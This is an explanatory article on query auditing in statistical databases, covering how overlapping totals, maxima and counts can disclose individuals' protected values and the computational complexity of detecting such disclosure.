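# How hard it is to check whether a history of answered queries discloses a protected value

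## What does it mean for a series of answers to disclose a protected value?

Query auditing means checking a record of questions and answers to see whether someone could combine the answers to work out a fact that the database's owner wants to keep secret. It developed in the 1970s around statistical databases, such as a census or a hospital's files, whose owners let researchers see totals, averages and counts but never one person's record. Simple arithmetic on overlapping totals can reveal a fact about one person.

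Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, an article of March 1979, showed how with an invented university college of twelve employees. Five of the twelve are women:

| Name | Department | Position | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |
| Dodd | Computer science | Professor | $15,000 |
| Flynn | Statistics | Professor | $22,000 |
| Irons | Computer science | Student | $3,000 |
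| Knapp | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |

A user knows everyone's department and position but nobody's salary. The user asks for the total salary of all the women and gets $90,000, then asks for the same total without computer science professors and gets $75,000. Dodd is the only female computer science professor, so the $15,000 difference is her salary. A rule against questions about very small groups would not have prevented this, since the first question covers five people and the second covers four.

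### The formal problem

Suppose a database holds n records, and record i contains a protected value xᵢ, such as a salary. A query names a subset S of the records and a function f, typically the sum, the maximum or the count of records with some property. The database returns the exact value of f on the values in S, without rounding or adding noise. A user's query history is the list (S₁, f₁, a₁), …, (Sₘ, fₘ, aₘ) of all the queries the database has answered for that user, with their answers. If several users pool their answers, their lists count as one history.

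A consistent dataset is a list of permitted values y₁, …, yₙ that would have produced exactly those answers, so that computing fⱼ on the members of Sⱼ gives aⱼ for every j. The database's real content is always a consistent dataset. The history fully discloses record i's value if yᵢ is the same in every consistent dataset, because the user can then deduce it exactly. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) defined the compromise of a database this way.

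Whether an answer discloses a value depends on which values are permitted. If the total of two salaries is zero, both salaries must be zero, because a salary cannot be negative. If the entries were bank balances, which can be negative, the same total would not determine either one.

In the college, the first total alone is consistent with every list of five salaries that adds up to $90,000, so Dodd's salary could be anything from nothing to the whole sum. The second total alone puts no limit on Dodd's salary, since Dodd is not in the group. Every consistent dataset gives Dodd $15,000 only when the history contains both totals. Neither question is dangerous by itself, and if the user had asked them in the opposite order, the harmless-looking total for all the women would have completed the deduction. The same two answers still allow Cook's salary to be anything from nothing to $75,000.

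For this reason, Dobkin and colleagues thought that the protection mechanisms of operating systems would not carry over to databases. An operating system can split a complicated operation into accesses to single files and allow or deny each one separately, but protecting a statistical database requires considering everything the user has already learned.

Longer histories can bury the arithmetic. Dobkin and colleagues imagined nine political contributors, C1 to C9, and a database that releases only totals for contributors with something in common: their industry, their political leaning, the favour the administration shows them, or their region. There are twelve such totals, each covering three people, and no two of them together fix anyone's contribution. The whole set fixes all nine. To find C1's contribution, call it x, in thousands of dollars:

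- The Northeast total (C1, C4, C5) is 90 and the sugar industry's total (C4, C5, C6) is 120, so C6 gave x + 30.
- Contributors in high favour (C1, C6, C8) gave 510, so C8 gave 480 − 2x.
- The South (C3, C7, C8) gave 510, so C3 and C7 together gave 30 + 2x. Contributors in low favour (C3, C5, C7) gave 174, which leaves C5 with 144 − 2x.
- The Northeast total now gives C4 as x − 54. The Democrats' total (C1, C4, C7) of 186 gives C7 as 240 − 2x, so C3 gave 4x − 210, and the steel industry's total (C1, C2, C3) of 270 gives C2 as 480 − 5x.
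- The Republicans (C2, C5, C8) gave 564. Adding up the three expressions, 1,104 − 9x = 564, and x = 60.

C1 gave $60,000. The route uses eight of the twelve totals, and nobody reading them one at a time would see it coming.

### Narrowing a value without fixing it

A history of answers can do harm without fully disclosing a protected value. In partial disclosure, the answers narrow the value to a small range, or substantially change its probability, without determining it. Suppose a user asks for the total salary of the women in computer science, Dodd and Irons, and gets $18,000. The user then knows that Dodd earns between $0 and $18,000. If the user also knows that Dodd is a professor and that the college pays no professor less than $15,000, the range shrinks to between $15,000 and $18,000.

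Definitions of disclosure vary. Jonsson and Krokhin (2008), in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*, ask whether the protected value takes at most k different values across all the datasets consistent with the answers, so k = 1 is full disclosure. If salaries come in whole thousands, Dodd's has four possibilities left, so the answer is yes for k = 4 and no for k = 3. Denning and colleagues also count ruling out a value as disclosure, which they call negative compromise. Adam and Wortmann's 1989 survey, *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, adds a statistical definition for numbers, in which partial disclosure occurs when a user can form an estimate whose variance is below a threshold that the database's administrator has set.

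The professors' minimum salary in the example came from outside the database. The formal problem can easily include such knowledge as one more condition that a consistent dataset has to meet. For example, a user who already knows C1's contribution needs only two totals to find C6's, since C6 = sugar − Northeast + C1, or 120 − 90 + 60 = 90. But an auditor can include only what the auditor knows the user to know. Adam and Wortmann cite a case from 1963, when the US Census Bureau reportedly gave the American Medical Association a statistical list of 188 doctors in Illinois. The list had more than two dozen categories, each subdivided so finely by medical specialty and area of residence that a reader could identify individual doctors.

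### Who posed the problem, and what for

People had been publishing attacks on statistical databases since at least 1970, when Hoffman and Miller described a simple way to extract a personal dossier using only counts. Two articles in early 1979 gave mathematical form to the general question of when a set of answers reveals a value. Reiss (1979), in *Security in databases*, treated it as a problem in combinatorics, the mathematics of finite arrangements. Dobkin and colleagues, whose article came out two months later, had the census in mind. Such a database contains records of individuals, and no sequence of queries should let anyone deduce exact information about one of them.

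Neither article supplied a working auditor. In *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982) report that researchers first proposed auditing as the inspection of log trails by hand. Chin and Ozsoyoglu set out to replace this with a program. They wanted to protect every individual in a small database, where they judged most existing safeguards ineffective or inefficient. They found a way to compress the sequence of answered queries into a finite store and check that store for compromise.

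Such a check can be used offline or online. In offline auditing, the auditor examines a completed query history for disclosure after the answers have gone out. In online auditing, queries arrive one at a time, and the auditor decides whether to answer or deny each one. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, describe this as the difference between detecting breaches and preventing them. Online auditing is harder to get right than running the offline check on the history plus one more answer, because a refusal can itself reveal information.

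The auditor also has to decide whether to check for disclosure of one named person's value or of anyone's. The two totals for the college, for example, disclose someone's salary but not Cook's. A hospital worried about one well-known patient wants the first kind of check, and a census bureau that has promised confidentiality to everybody wants the second. Jonsson and Krokhin study the named version, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied the other in a 2003 analysis of sum queries. An auditor can answer the question about anyone by running an algorithm for a named value once for each of the n records, so the named version is at least as hard, up to a factor of n.

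### P, NP, coNP and completeness

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how fast the time to solve them grows with the length of the input. P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. This is the usual formal definition of "fast". Trying every possibility can take far more steps. A database with one yes-or-no entry for each of 100 people has 2¹⁰⁰ possible contents, about 10³⁰, whereas the cube of 100 is a million.

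NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Deciding whether any dataset fits a list of sums, maxima and counts is in NP, because a dataset that fits is a proof. To check it, an algorithm recomputes the answers and compares them with the list. Finding such a dataset may take far longer. coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs of this kind. Every problem in P belongs to both classes, because a polynomial-time algorithm can decide the answer without a proof.

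Full disclosure is a coNP problem. Two datasets that are consistent with a history but differ on Dodd's salary prove that the history does not disclose it. Suppose the history contains only the total of $90,000. The real dataset has salaries (in thousands) of 25, 15, 22, 3 and 25. In a second dataset, Cook earns 24 and Dodd 16, and the rest stay the same. A checker adds up each list, confirms that both come to 90, and sees that the entries for Dodd differ. With m queries over n records, this takes roughly 2mn steps.

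The same idea covers the other versions of the question. A set of k + 1 consistent datasets that all differ on a value proves that the history has not narrowed it to k possibilities. One consistent dataset, together with another for each of the n records that differs from the first on that record, proves that nobody's value is exposed. Jonsson and Krokhin observe that deciding whether a named value is disclosed stays in coNP whatever kinds of query the database allows, provided the protected values come from a finite set.

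Nobody knows of an equally general kind of short proof that a history does disclose a protected value. Proving that a history discloses Dodd's salary means proving that every dataset consistent with the answers gives the same figure. In the college example, one subtraction proves this, because the queries are sums over ordinary numbers, for which fast checking algorithms exist. When the protected value is a yes or a no, there may be no such shortcut.

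A problem in coNP can be easy, since coNP contains all of P. The sign of difficulty is completeness. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for a complete problem would therefore yield fast algorithms for the whole class, so the coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. An algorithm that decides a question also decides its negation, with yes and no swapped, so a fast algorithm for any problem in either group would prove that P = NP. Chin and Ozsoyoglu gave an early example of an NP-complete problem in this subject, which is to choose which queries to answer so as to release as much information as possible without compromising the database.

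Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody had proved it by late November 2026 (The News International, *AI and P vs NP problem*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had just released AI-written proofs of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. The Oxford researcher Varun Kanade says that P versus NP itself still needs new mathematical methods, according to a Chinese newspaper report on those proofs (张, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 2026).

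A proof that auditing is coNP-complete for some kind of query means that, unless P = NP, no algorithm gives the right verdict on every history of that kind in polynomial time. This limit concerns the hardest histories, which may be contrived ones that no real user would produce. It also concerns how running time grows, so a small database may still be manageable by brute force. For example, 30 yes-or-no entries have about a billion possible contents, which a computer can go through one by one. An auditor who accepts some false alarms and treats every doubtful history as unsafe does not have to solve the hard problem.

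The hardness of auditing should not reassure a database's owner, because a disclosure that is too hard for the auditor to find may still be easy for the user who chose the questions. Someone who asks for one total with Dodd in it and another without already knows what to subtract, and never has to solve the general problem.

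## Which query histories over ordinary numbers can be checked quickly?

If the protected values are ordinary numbers and the history consists of totals, a computer can check exactly for full disclosure using elimination, the method schools teach for solving simultaneous equations. Histories of maxima are even easier to check. Known limits on the values slow the check, but it still takes polynomial time. Checking becomes difficult when one history mixes different kinds of query.

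### Totals of values without limits

Some protected values have no natural lower or upper limit. Wang, Wijesekera and Jajodia (2003), in *OLAP Means On-Line Anti-Privacy*, give the example of salary adjustments, which may be negative. In 2002 Alice's salary rose by $1,000 and Bob's by $500, while Mary's fell by $2,000. A user who is allowed to see only totals asks for the total of all three adjustments and the total of Bob's and Mary's, then subtracts the second from the first to get Alice's.

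To turn this into a general test, write each query as a row with one column per record. Put a 1 in the column of each record that the query covers and a 0 in the others:

| Query | Alice | Bob | Mary | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | −500 |
| Bob and Mary | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1,500 |

The rows of a history form a matrix A, and the answers form a column b. A consistent dataset is any list x of n real numbers for which Ax = b. The row space of A is the set of all rows you can get by multiplying A's rows by numbers and adding the results. The unit vector eᵢ is the row with a 1 in column i and 0 everywhere else. Here, subtracting the second row from the first gives Alice's unit vector, (1, 0, 0), and the same subtraction on the answers gives $1,000.

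If the values may be any real number, a history of totals fully discloses record i's value exactly when eᵢ lies in the row space of A.

One half of the proof is immediate. If some combination of the rows gives eᵢ, then the same combination of the answers equals xᵢ in every consistent dataset, so the user can compute xᵢ.

For the other half, suppose that eᵢ is not in the row space. Then there is a list of numbers z that adds up to 0 over every group in the history but has a nonzero entry in place i. Such a z exists because the row space contains every row whose product with all lists that add up to 0 over every group is zero. If all those lists had a 0 in place i, eᵢ would be in the row space. Adding t times z to the real dataset, for any real number t, changes no answer, so the result is still a consistent dataset. Its i-th entry takes every real value as t varies, so the history does not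 disclose the real i-th entry.

The proof also shows that a history of totals over unlimited values either determines a value exactly or leaves it free to be any number, so it can't narrow a value to a range. The test uses only the matrix A, not the answers b, so an auditor can tell whether a total is safe to release before computing it. Neither property holds once the values have limits.

Averages need no separate treatment if the user knows the size of each group, because an average times the group's size is a total.

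### Audit Expert

Chin and Ozsoyoglu's program, Audit Expert, applies this test to each new query. Its compressed record of the history is a reduced matrix with the same row space, in which each stored row has a leading column of its own, where that row has a 1 and every other stored row has a 0. Written in terms of this textbook reduced form, the procedure is:

1. Write the new query as a row of 0s and 1s.
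2. Wherever the new row has a nonzero entry c in some stored row's leading column, subtract c times that stored row.
3. If only zeros remain, the user could already have worked out the answer. Answer the query and store nothing.
4. Otherwise pick a column where the remaining row is not zero, and divide the row by its entry there, so that the entry becomes 1. This is the new row's leading column. Subtract multiples of the new row from the stored rows until they all have 0 in that column, then store the new row.
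5. Look for a row with exactly one nonzero entry. If there is one, answering would disclose that record's value, so deny the query and restore the old matrix. If there is none, answer.

The rule concerns every combination of rows, but step 5 needs to look for unit vectors only among the stored rows because they are in reduced form. In any combination of these rows, the entry in a row's leading column equals the multiple of that row used. A unit vector has one nonzero entry, so it can be a combination of only one stored row, and that row must be the unit vector itself.

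A history of three pair totals shows the procedure at work. Persons 1 and 2 together earn 90, persons 2 and 3 earn 110, and persons 1 and 3 earn 100 (in thousands). The stored matrix, with the answers alongside, develops as follows:

| After query | Stored rows |
|---|---|
| {1,2} = 90 | (1, 1, 0) → 90 |
| {2,3} = 110 | (1, 0, −1) → −20 and (0, 1, 1) → 110 |
| {1,3} = 100 | (1, 0, 0) → 40, (0, 1, 0) → 50 and (0, 0, 1) → 60 |

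After two queries, every row has two nonzero entries, so no salary is exposed. The third query is (1, 0, 1), with answer 100. Subtracting the first stored row leaves (0, 0, 2) with answer 120, and halving that gives (0, 0, 1) with answer 60, which exposes the third salary. Clearing the third column from the other rows then exposes the other two. No two of the three groups differ by a single person, so an auditor looking only for the kind of subtraction that exposed Dodd's salary would miss this disclosure.

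Another example has four people and queries on the pairs {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {4,1}, with totals 90, 110, 130 and 110. After three queries the stored rows are (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, −1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The fourth query reduces to zeros because its answer already follows from the first three, as 90 − 110 + 130 = 110. No row has a single nonzero entry, so the history discloses no one's value. The list z = (1, −1, 1, −1) confirms this, since raising persons 1 and 3 by any amount and lowering persons 2 and 4 by the same amount leaves all four totals unchanged.

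The difference between the two cases is whether the ring of pairs has odd or even length. Each person's salary is a known total minus the previous person's, so person 1's unknown salary x₁ appears with alternating signs around the ring. If the ring is odd, the sign has reversed by the time we return to person 1, and the equation x₁ = c − x₁ has one solution. If it is even, the sign is unchanged and the equation is true whatever x₁ is. The same applies to any history of pair totals, drawn with people as points and each queried pair as a line. An odd ring reveals the salary of everyone connected to it. If a connected part of the drawing has no odd ring, its people can be split into two groups with every line running between the groups, and raising all salaries in one group while lowering all those in the other by the same amount changes no total.

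### What the check costs

Steps 2 and 4 each go through the stored rows at most once, and every row has n entries. Independent rows cannot outnumber the columns, so there are never more than n rows, however long the history is. With n rows every value would be exposed, so a safe history needs at most n − 1. A safe history of a million queries about a thousand records therefore shrinks to 999 rows or fewer. *Auditing Interval-Based Inference*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, gives a time at most proportional to n² per query and to mn² for a history of m queries. Wang and colleagues give a time per query proportional to mn, which agrees with the n² bound while the history is shorter than the database. Each pass also checks every person in the database, so protecting everybody takes no longer than protecting one named person.

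For a thousand records, this takes a few million arithmetic steps per query, which a modern computer does in well under a second. For a million records, it takes trillions. Adam and Wortmann concluded in 1989 that the method suited small databases. Wang and colleagues considered it impractical for OLAP, the software that business analysts use to explore large data warehouses, because analysts expect instant answers to queries that cover huge numbers of records.

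Checking can be much faster when the form of the queries is restricted. Suppose n records have a fixed order, such as by age, and every query is for the total of consecutive records. Let P₀ = 0 and let Pⱼ be the total of the first j values. The total of records a to b is then P_b − P_{a−1}, so each answered query links points a−1 and b among the points 0, 1, …, n. Value i is Pᵢ − Pᵢ₋₁, and a user can work it out if and only if a chain of links joins points i−1 and i. For example, the totals of records 1–5, 4–5 and 1–2 link 0 with 5, 3 with 5, and 0 with 2. The chain 2–0–5–3 joins points 2 and 3, so the user can find the third value by subtracting the other two totals from the first. Adam and Wortmann report that in 1984 Chin and colleagues reduced the time needed to check such a query to an amount proportional to n, as long as there have been fewer than n queries.

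Restricting queries to ranges makes the check faster but does not make the answers safe. Wang and colleagues study tables with several dimensions, such as year by employee, where each query totals a rectangular block and the system refuses blocks below a minimum size. In two dimensions, an attacker can work out the total of a forbidden block by finding a permitted block diagonally adjacent to it. The attacker asks for the totals of the permitted block, the rectangle that encloses both blocks, and the two strips of that rectangle that each contain the permitted block and one of its neighbours. The forbidden total is the rectangle minus both strips plus the permitted block. Their algorithm needs k + 2 such queries in k dimensions and always succeeds if the minimum size is at most 1/3ᵏ of all the records, which is one ninth in two dimensions.

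Audit Expert also accepts any total that covers two people, because a row with two 1s is not a unit vector. If the user is one of the two, the answer reveals the other's salary. An administrator who knows which values the user already has can account for this by deleting the columns for those values. Adam and Wortmann rated the method's robustness very low because it releases statistics on such small groups.

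### Values with known limits

Users know limits on most real quantities, such as salaries, ages (below 130) and exam marks (0 to 100). Li and colleagues give a minimal example in which two values add up to 5 and each lies between 1 and 3. If the first were below 2, the second would exceed 3, so both lie between 2 and 3. Knowing the sum halves the range of each value. The matrix test reports no disclosure because its only row, (1, 1), is not a unit vector.

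If a group's values total b, the smallest value a member can have is b minus the sum of the others' upper limits, or the member's own lower limit if that is larger. The largest is b minus the sum of the others' lower limits, or the member's own upper limit if that is smaller. In the example, where two values between 1 and 3 total 5, each value must be at least 5 − 3 = 2, and the upper limit stays at 3 because 5 − 1 = 4 is larger. A total of 4 would leave each value anywhere between 1 and 3, as before the query, and a total of 6 would fix both at 3. So when values have limits, the auditor has to consider the answers as well as the groups.

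Combining queries narrows ranges further. In another of their examples, models A and C of a product sold 200 units together and models A and B sold 4,200. Sales cannot be negative, so A sold at most 200, and B sold between 4,000 and 4,200. A competitor would learn B's sales to within about 5%, though not the exact sales of any model.

Li and colleagues check for this with linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity that has to satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. For each record k, the auditor solves two problems over the same conditions:

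- find the smallest xₖ such that Ax = b and every value is within its limits;
- find the largest xₖ under the same conditions.

Under their definition, the history discloses record k's value if the gap between the two results is smaller than a tolerance that the database's owner has set for that record, such as 5% of the true value. Disclosure is full if the gap is zero. Every value between the smallest and largest results is also possible, because any weighted average of two consistent datasets gives the same totals and stays within the limits. Without outside information, the user therefore cannot narrow the range any further.

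Interval auditing over real numbers takes polynomial time because linear programming does. With Karmarkar's algorithm, which Li and colleagues chose, the worst-case bound for a full audit is proportional to mn^5.5, compared with mn² for Audit Expert. At a thousand records, the first expression is about 30 billion times the second. Linear programming software usually runs far faster than these bounds suggest, but an auditor that solves 2n problems from scratch before each answer still repeats a lot of work.

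Lu, Li and colleagues (2009), in *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure*, removed much of the repeated calculation. Their method stores a compact record of the previous evaluation and updates the existing bounds when a query arrives. This works because a new answer can only rule out datasets, so each person's range of possible values shrinks or stays the same. If the dataset that gave person k's lowest possible value also agrees with the new answer, that lower bound doesn't need to be recalculated. In their experiments, the method ran about 30 times faster than earlier solutions.

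All this assumes that a value can be any number within its limits, including fractions. If the values must be whole numbers, Li and colleagues show that interval auditing is NP-hard, because yes-or-no data is the special case where every value is 0 or 1. An auditor can still run the linear programs as if fractions were allowed, but may miss disclosures. For example, if two whole numbers between 0 and 3 add up to 5, one is 2 and the other is 3. The linear programs correctly give a range of 2 to 3 for each, but the user knows that each must be exactly 2 or 3.

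### Totals as flows in a network

For values that are only known not to be negative, some histories have a structure that allows faster methods than general linear programming. The four pair totals from the earlier example can be written as the margins of a table:

| | Column A | Column B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | x₂ | x₁ | 90 |
| Row 2 | x₃ | x₄ | 130 |
| Total | 110 | 110 | 220 |

The table can be treated as a transport plan in which the rows supply 90 and 130 units, the columns receive 110 each, and each cell is the amount sent along one route. Every consistent dataset is a plan that meets these supplies and demands without sending a negative amount. The highest possible value of a cell is its true value plus the most that can be added to its route while the other routes adjust to keep the row and column totals the same.

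Suppose the true values are x₁ = 40, x₂ = 50, x₃ = 60 and x₄ = 70. Raising x₃ by t forces x₂ and x₄ down by t and x₁ up by t. x₂ reaches zero first, at t = 50, so x₃ can be at most 110. Lowering x₃ lowers x₁ by the same amount, and x₁ reaches zero after a drop of 40, so x₃ is at least 20. Audit Expert correctly reports that the answers would not limit any single salary if salaries could be any number, positive or negative, but a user who knows that salaries are not negative has learned that person 3 earns between 20 and 110. In a larger table, a change in one value can be offset in many ways, and the total amount that can be offset is a maximum flow, which fast algorithms compute.

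Not every history has this form. In *Computational issues connected with the protection of sensitive statistics by auditing sum-queries*, Malvestuto and Moscarini (1998) summarise the answered totals in a query map. Records covered by the same queries can be grouped together, since the answers don't show how a group's total divides among its members. But m queries can sort records into as many as 2ᵐ − 1 groups, so the size of a map may be exponential in the number of queries. Malvestuto and Moscarini therefore restrict which queries the system answers, so that the map is always a graph, with points for queries and lines joining them for groups of records. Since a line has two ends, a record can count towards at most two answered totals. As a result, the system refuses some harmless queries. *Auditing sum-queries to make a statistical database secure* (Malvestuto, Mezzini and Moscarini, 2006)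 later showed that the procedure for answering queries takes polynomial time when the underlying model is graphical in this sense.

### Maxima and minima

The answer to a maximum query shows that no value in the group exceeds it and that at least one equals it. The matrix test cannot express the second fact, but a simpler test works.

For each record i, let uᵢ be the smallest answer among the maximum queries that cover it, or infinity if no query does. This is the best upper bound that the history gives directly. An extreme element of a query with answer a is a record in the query whose bound uᵢ equals a, so it could be the one that reaches the maximum. In slides, Shmatikov credits Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan with the theorem that a history of maximum queries discloses a record's value exactly when that record is the only extreme element of some query.

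If record i is the only extreme element of a query with answer a, every other member has an upper bound below a. Some member must equal a, so xᵢ = a.

Conversely, suppose record i is not the only extreme element of any query. Set each record to its upper bound, or to any number if it has no bound. This dataset is consistent with the history because no member of a group exceeds the group's answer, and at least one member equals it. That member is the one that reaches the maximum in the real database, since its bound must equal the answer. Now lower only record i's value, by any amount. Every query still has another extreme element at its maximum, so the second dataset is also consistent. The two datasets differ on record i, so the history does not disclose its value.

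Suppose the history is max{1,2} = 9 and max{1,3} = 4. Record 1 is at most 4, because it appears in both queries, record 2 is at most 9, and record 3 is at most 4. The only extreme element of the first query is record 2, so x₂ = 9. The second query has two extreme elements, records 1 and 3, and either could be 4 while the other is anything lower. If the second answer had been 9, all three bounds would be 9, both queries would have two extreme elements, and the history would disclose nothing. Whether a history of maximum queries discloses a value therefore depends on the answers, which causes difficulties for an auditor who has to decide live whether to refuse a query.

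The check makes two passes through the history, one to compute the bounds and one to count extreme elements, so its running time is proportional to the total size of the groups. A history of minima can be checked the same way with all the signs reversed. Each record's lower bound is the largest minimum among the queries that cover it, and the history discloses the value of any record that is the only one in a group that could equal the group's minimum.

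### Choosing the largest safe set of answers

A database's owner may want to answer as many of a list of requested queries as possible without disclosing anybody's value. This is much harder than checking a given history. Chin and Ozsoyoglu's 1982 NP-completeness result was for a problem of this kind, and Chin (1986) showed in *Security problems on inference control for SUM, MAX, and MIN queries* that finding the largest safe subset is NP-hard even if all the queries are totals, or all are maxima.

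Choosing the largest safe set of totals is hard even when each total covers only two people. A set of these pair totals is safe exactly when it contains no odd ring, which means that the people can be split into two groups with every answered pair taking one member from each. The largest safe set therefore comes from the split that separates as many of the requested pairs as possible. Finding that split is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard. With five people and all ten pairs requested, the best split is two against three, and the owner can release six totals.

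For maxima, one can translate another standard NP-hard problem, finding the largest set of points in a graph with no two joined by a line, into finding the largest safe set of queries. Give each point v two records, s_v and t_v, and a query max{s_v, t_v} with answer 4. Give each line between points u and v a record p with value 9, and a query max{p, s_u, s_v} with answer 9. If the owner answers the queries for both u and v, then s_u and s_v are at most 4, so the line's query reveals that p is 9. If the owner leaves out either point's query, another record in the line's query could be 9, so the line's query is safe. An owner who has left out a line's query can restore it and leave out the query of one of its end points instead, without answering fewer queries. So some largest safe set contains all the line queries, and the points whose queries it also contains form a largest set with no two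 joined.

Finding the largest set of answers that is safe to release is hard, but finding a set close to that size can be easy. For pair totals, an owner can place people in the two camps one at a time, putting each person in the camp opposite at least half of the already placed people with whom they share a requested total. At least half of the requested totals then pair people from different camps, and those totals are safe to release.

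The problem also changes if the owner can choose in advance from all possible totals, regardless of what users request. With an even number of people, the owner can divide them into two equal halves and answer any total that covers as many people from one half as from the other. Raising every value in the first half by t and lowering every value in the second half by t changes none of these totals, so all of them are safe to answer together. With ten people, this allows totals for 251 of the 1,023 possible groups, and a theorem that Paul Erdős proved in 1945 implies that no safe choice allows more. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* (1996) calls choosing the totals in advance the static mode of Audit Expert. Static mode takes much less time and storage than checking queries as they arrive, so it suits large databases too, but it may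 rule out the totals that users most need. The same article studies a hybrid mode, in which the owner first guarantees answers to a limited number of users' queries and then adds as many others as possible. Doing this optimally is NP-complete in general, though some restricted cases can be solved in polynomial time.

### Histories that mix kinds of query

A mixed history can disclose a value even when separate tests on its totals, maxima and minima find nothing. Suppose max{1,2} = 9, max{1,3} = 9 and min{2,3} = 4. Every query has two extreme elements, so neither the test for maxima nor the test for minima finds a disclosure. But person 2 or person 3 must have the value 4, and that person's maximum with person 1 is 9, so x₁ = 9.

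How hard it is to check a mixture of maxima and minima depends on whether two records may hold the same value. If all values are different, exactly one person holds each answer, and that person belongs to every group for which the database gave that answer. A person can hold only an answer that equals their own upper or lower bound. Finding a consistent dataset then means assigning each answer to a different eligible person, which matching algorithms can do in polynomial time. The history discloses someone's value exactly when that person holds the same answer in every possible assignment. An algorithm can test this by forbidding the person from holding that answer and checking whether a complete assignment still exists. If none does, the value is disclosed.

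If people may share the same value, the problem becomes intractable. Suppose every maximum in the history is 9 and every minimum is 4. Each maximum query then requires at least one member of its group to have 9, and each minimum query requires at least one to have 4. Lists of such requirements can express any instance of satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so that every condition in a list holds. Now add two people, Y and Z, with max{Y,Z} = 9 and min{Y,Z} = 4, and include Y in all the other maximum queries and Z in all the other minimum queries. If Y has 9 and Z has 4, they satisfy every query by themselves. Y can have 4 and Z can have 9 only if the other people can meet all the original requirements without them. So the history discloses Y's value exactly when the original list cannot be satisfied, and a fast method of checking for disclosure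 would also solve satisfiability quickly.

Chin proved that histories mixing totals and maxima are also hard to check. Suppose two real numbers have a total of 1 and a maximum of 1. One of them equals 1, so the other is 0, but the answers don't reveal which is which. A history can do this to any number of pairs and then include totals over one member from each of several pairs. Those totals count the 1s among the chosen members. Checking mixed histories of totals and maxima is therefore at least as hard as checking counts of yes-or-no data, which is coNP-complete.

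Lu, Vaidya and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, nevertheless present an auditor for mixed totals, maxima, minima and deviations. They model the auditing task as a series of convex optimisation problems, a class that includes linear programming and has fast algorithms. Chin's result implies that, unless P = NP, no such method can be exact on every mixed history and always keep the series short. The answer to a maximum query sets an upper limit on the group's values, which is a convex condition, but it also requires some member to reach that limit, which is not convex. An exact auditor may have to consider each choice of that member separately. Ten maximum queries over separate groups of ten people allow 10¹⁰ combinations of choices.

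## Why does checking become hard when the protected value is a yes or no?

Many private facts are a yes or a no, such as whether a patient has a particular illness. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, the number of yeses in a group is the total of its values, so a history of counts is a history of totals. Elimination quickly checks totals of numbers that can take any value. It can also be run on a history of counts, but it can miss a disclosure there.

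### A disclosure that elimination misses

An example in Shmatikov's slides has four yes-or-no values, x, y, z and w. Suppose that they belong to four patients and that a hospital says how many in each of three groups have an illness:

| Group | Number ill |
|---|---|
| x, y, w | 1 |
| y, z | 1 |
| x, z | 1 |

The last two answers give y = 1 − z and x = 1 − z, and putting these into the first gives w = 2z − 1. If the values could be any numbers, z could be anything, such as z = 3 with x = y = −2 and w = 5. No combination of the rows is a unit vector, so Audit Expert would release all three answers. But a patient's value is 0 or 1. If z were 0, w would be −1, so z must be 1, which makes w = 1 and x = y = 0, and the three counts disclose all four diagnoses.

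Elimination can miss disclosures here, though the ones it finds are real. The proof that it finds them all relied on a line of datasets that give the same answers. When entries can be any number, every point on that line is a possible dataset, but here only one point has entries that are all 0 or 1.

As with other limited values, whether a count is safe depends on its answer. Shmatikov points out that if everyone in a group has the value 1, the count exposes them all. Every count is therefore dangerous for some possible data, and an auditor who refused questions on that basis would have to refuse them all. To answer any, the auditor has to look at the real values.

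Adding the limits 0 and 1 to the linear programs from interval auditing, then keeping only the whole numbers in the resulting ranges, catches some disclosures but not all. In the example, the programs give a range of ½ to 1 for z and 0 to ½ for each of x and y. The only whole numbers in those ranges are 1 for z and 0 for x and y, which implies that w = 1.

### The theorem and a short proof

In *Auditing Boolean Attributes*, Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2000) proved that deciding whether a history of sums of yes-or-no values discloses anybody's value is coNP-complete. The journal version appeared in 2003.

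Jonsson and Krokhin give a very short proof for the version that asks about one named record. It starts from one-in-three satisfiability, an NP-complete problem. The input is a list of triples of variables, and the task is to give each variable the value 0 or 1 so that every triple contains exactly one 1. The translation into auditing has three steps:

1. Make each variable a record in a database.
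2. Turn each triple (a, b, c) into an answered query, a + b + c = 1.
3. Add one more record, v, that no query covers, and ask whether the history discloses v.

If the triples have a solution, some consistent datasets have v = 0 and others have v = 1, so the history does not disclose v. If they have no solution, no datasets are consistent. The statement "v has the same value in every consistent dataset" is then true because there are no exceptions, so the history formally counts as disclosing v. An auditor who could always answer quickly could therefore solve one-in-three satisfiability quickly.

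Four variables a, b, c and d are enough to make an impossible list. Suppose each of the four possible triples contains exactly one 1, so that each triple sums to 1. Every variable appears in three triples, so adding the four equations gives 3(a + b + c + d) = 4, which no whole numbers satisfy.

### Do truthful answers make the problem easier?

A database owner could fairly object that no hospital would produce that history, because truthful answers are always consistent with at least one dataset, the real one. Since no query covers v, an auditor who sees only truthful histories can immediately say that v is safe. The auditor also holds the real data and might find a way to use it.

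Jonsson and Krokhin explicitly count an impossible history as a disclosure. They contrast auditing with the frozen variable problem, which is the same except that the answer is "no" when no set of values fits the conditions. That problem is complete for a different class, DP, whose problems each combine an NP question with a coNP question. The two problems have the same answer on every truthful history, so the difference between them does not resolve the owner's objection.

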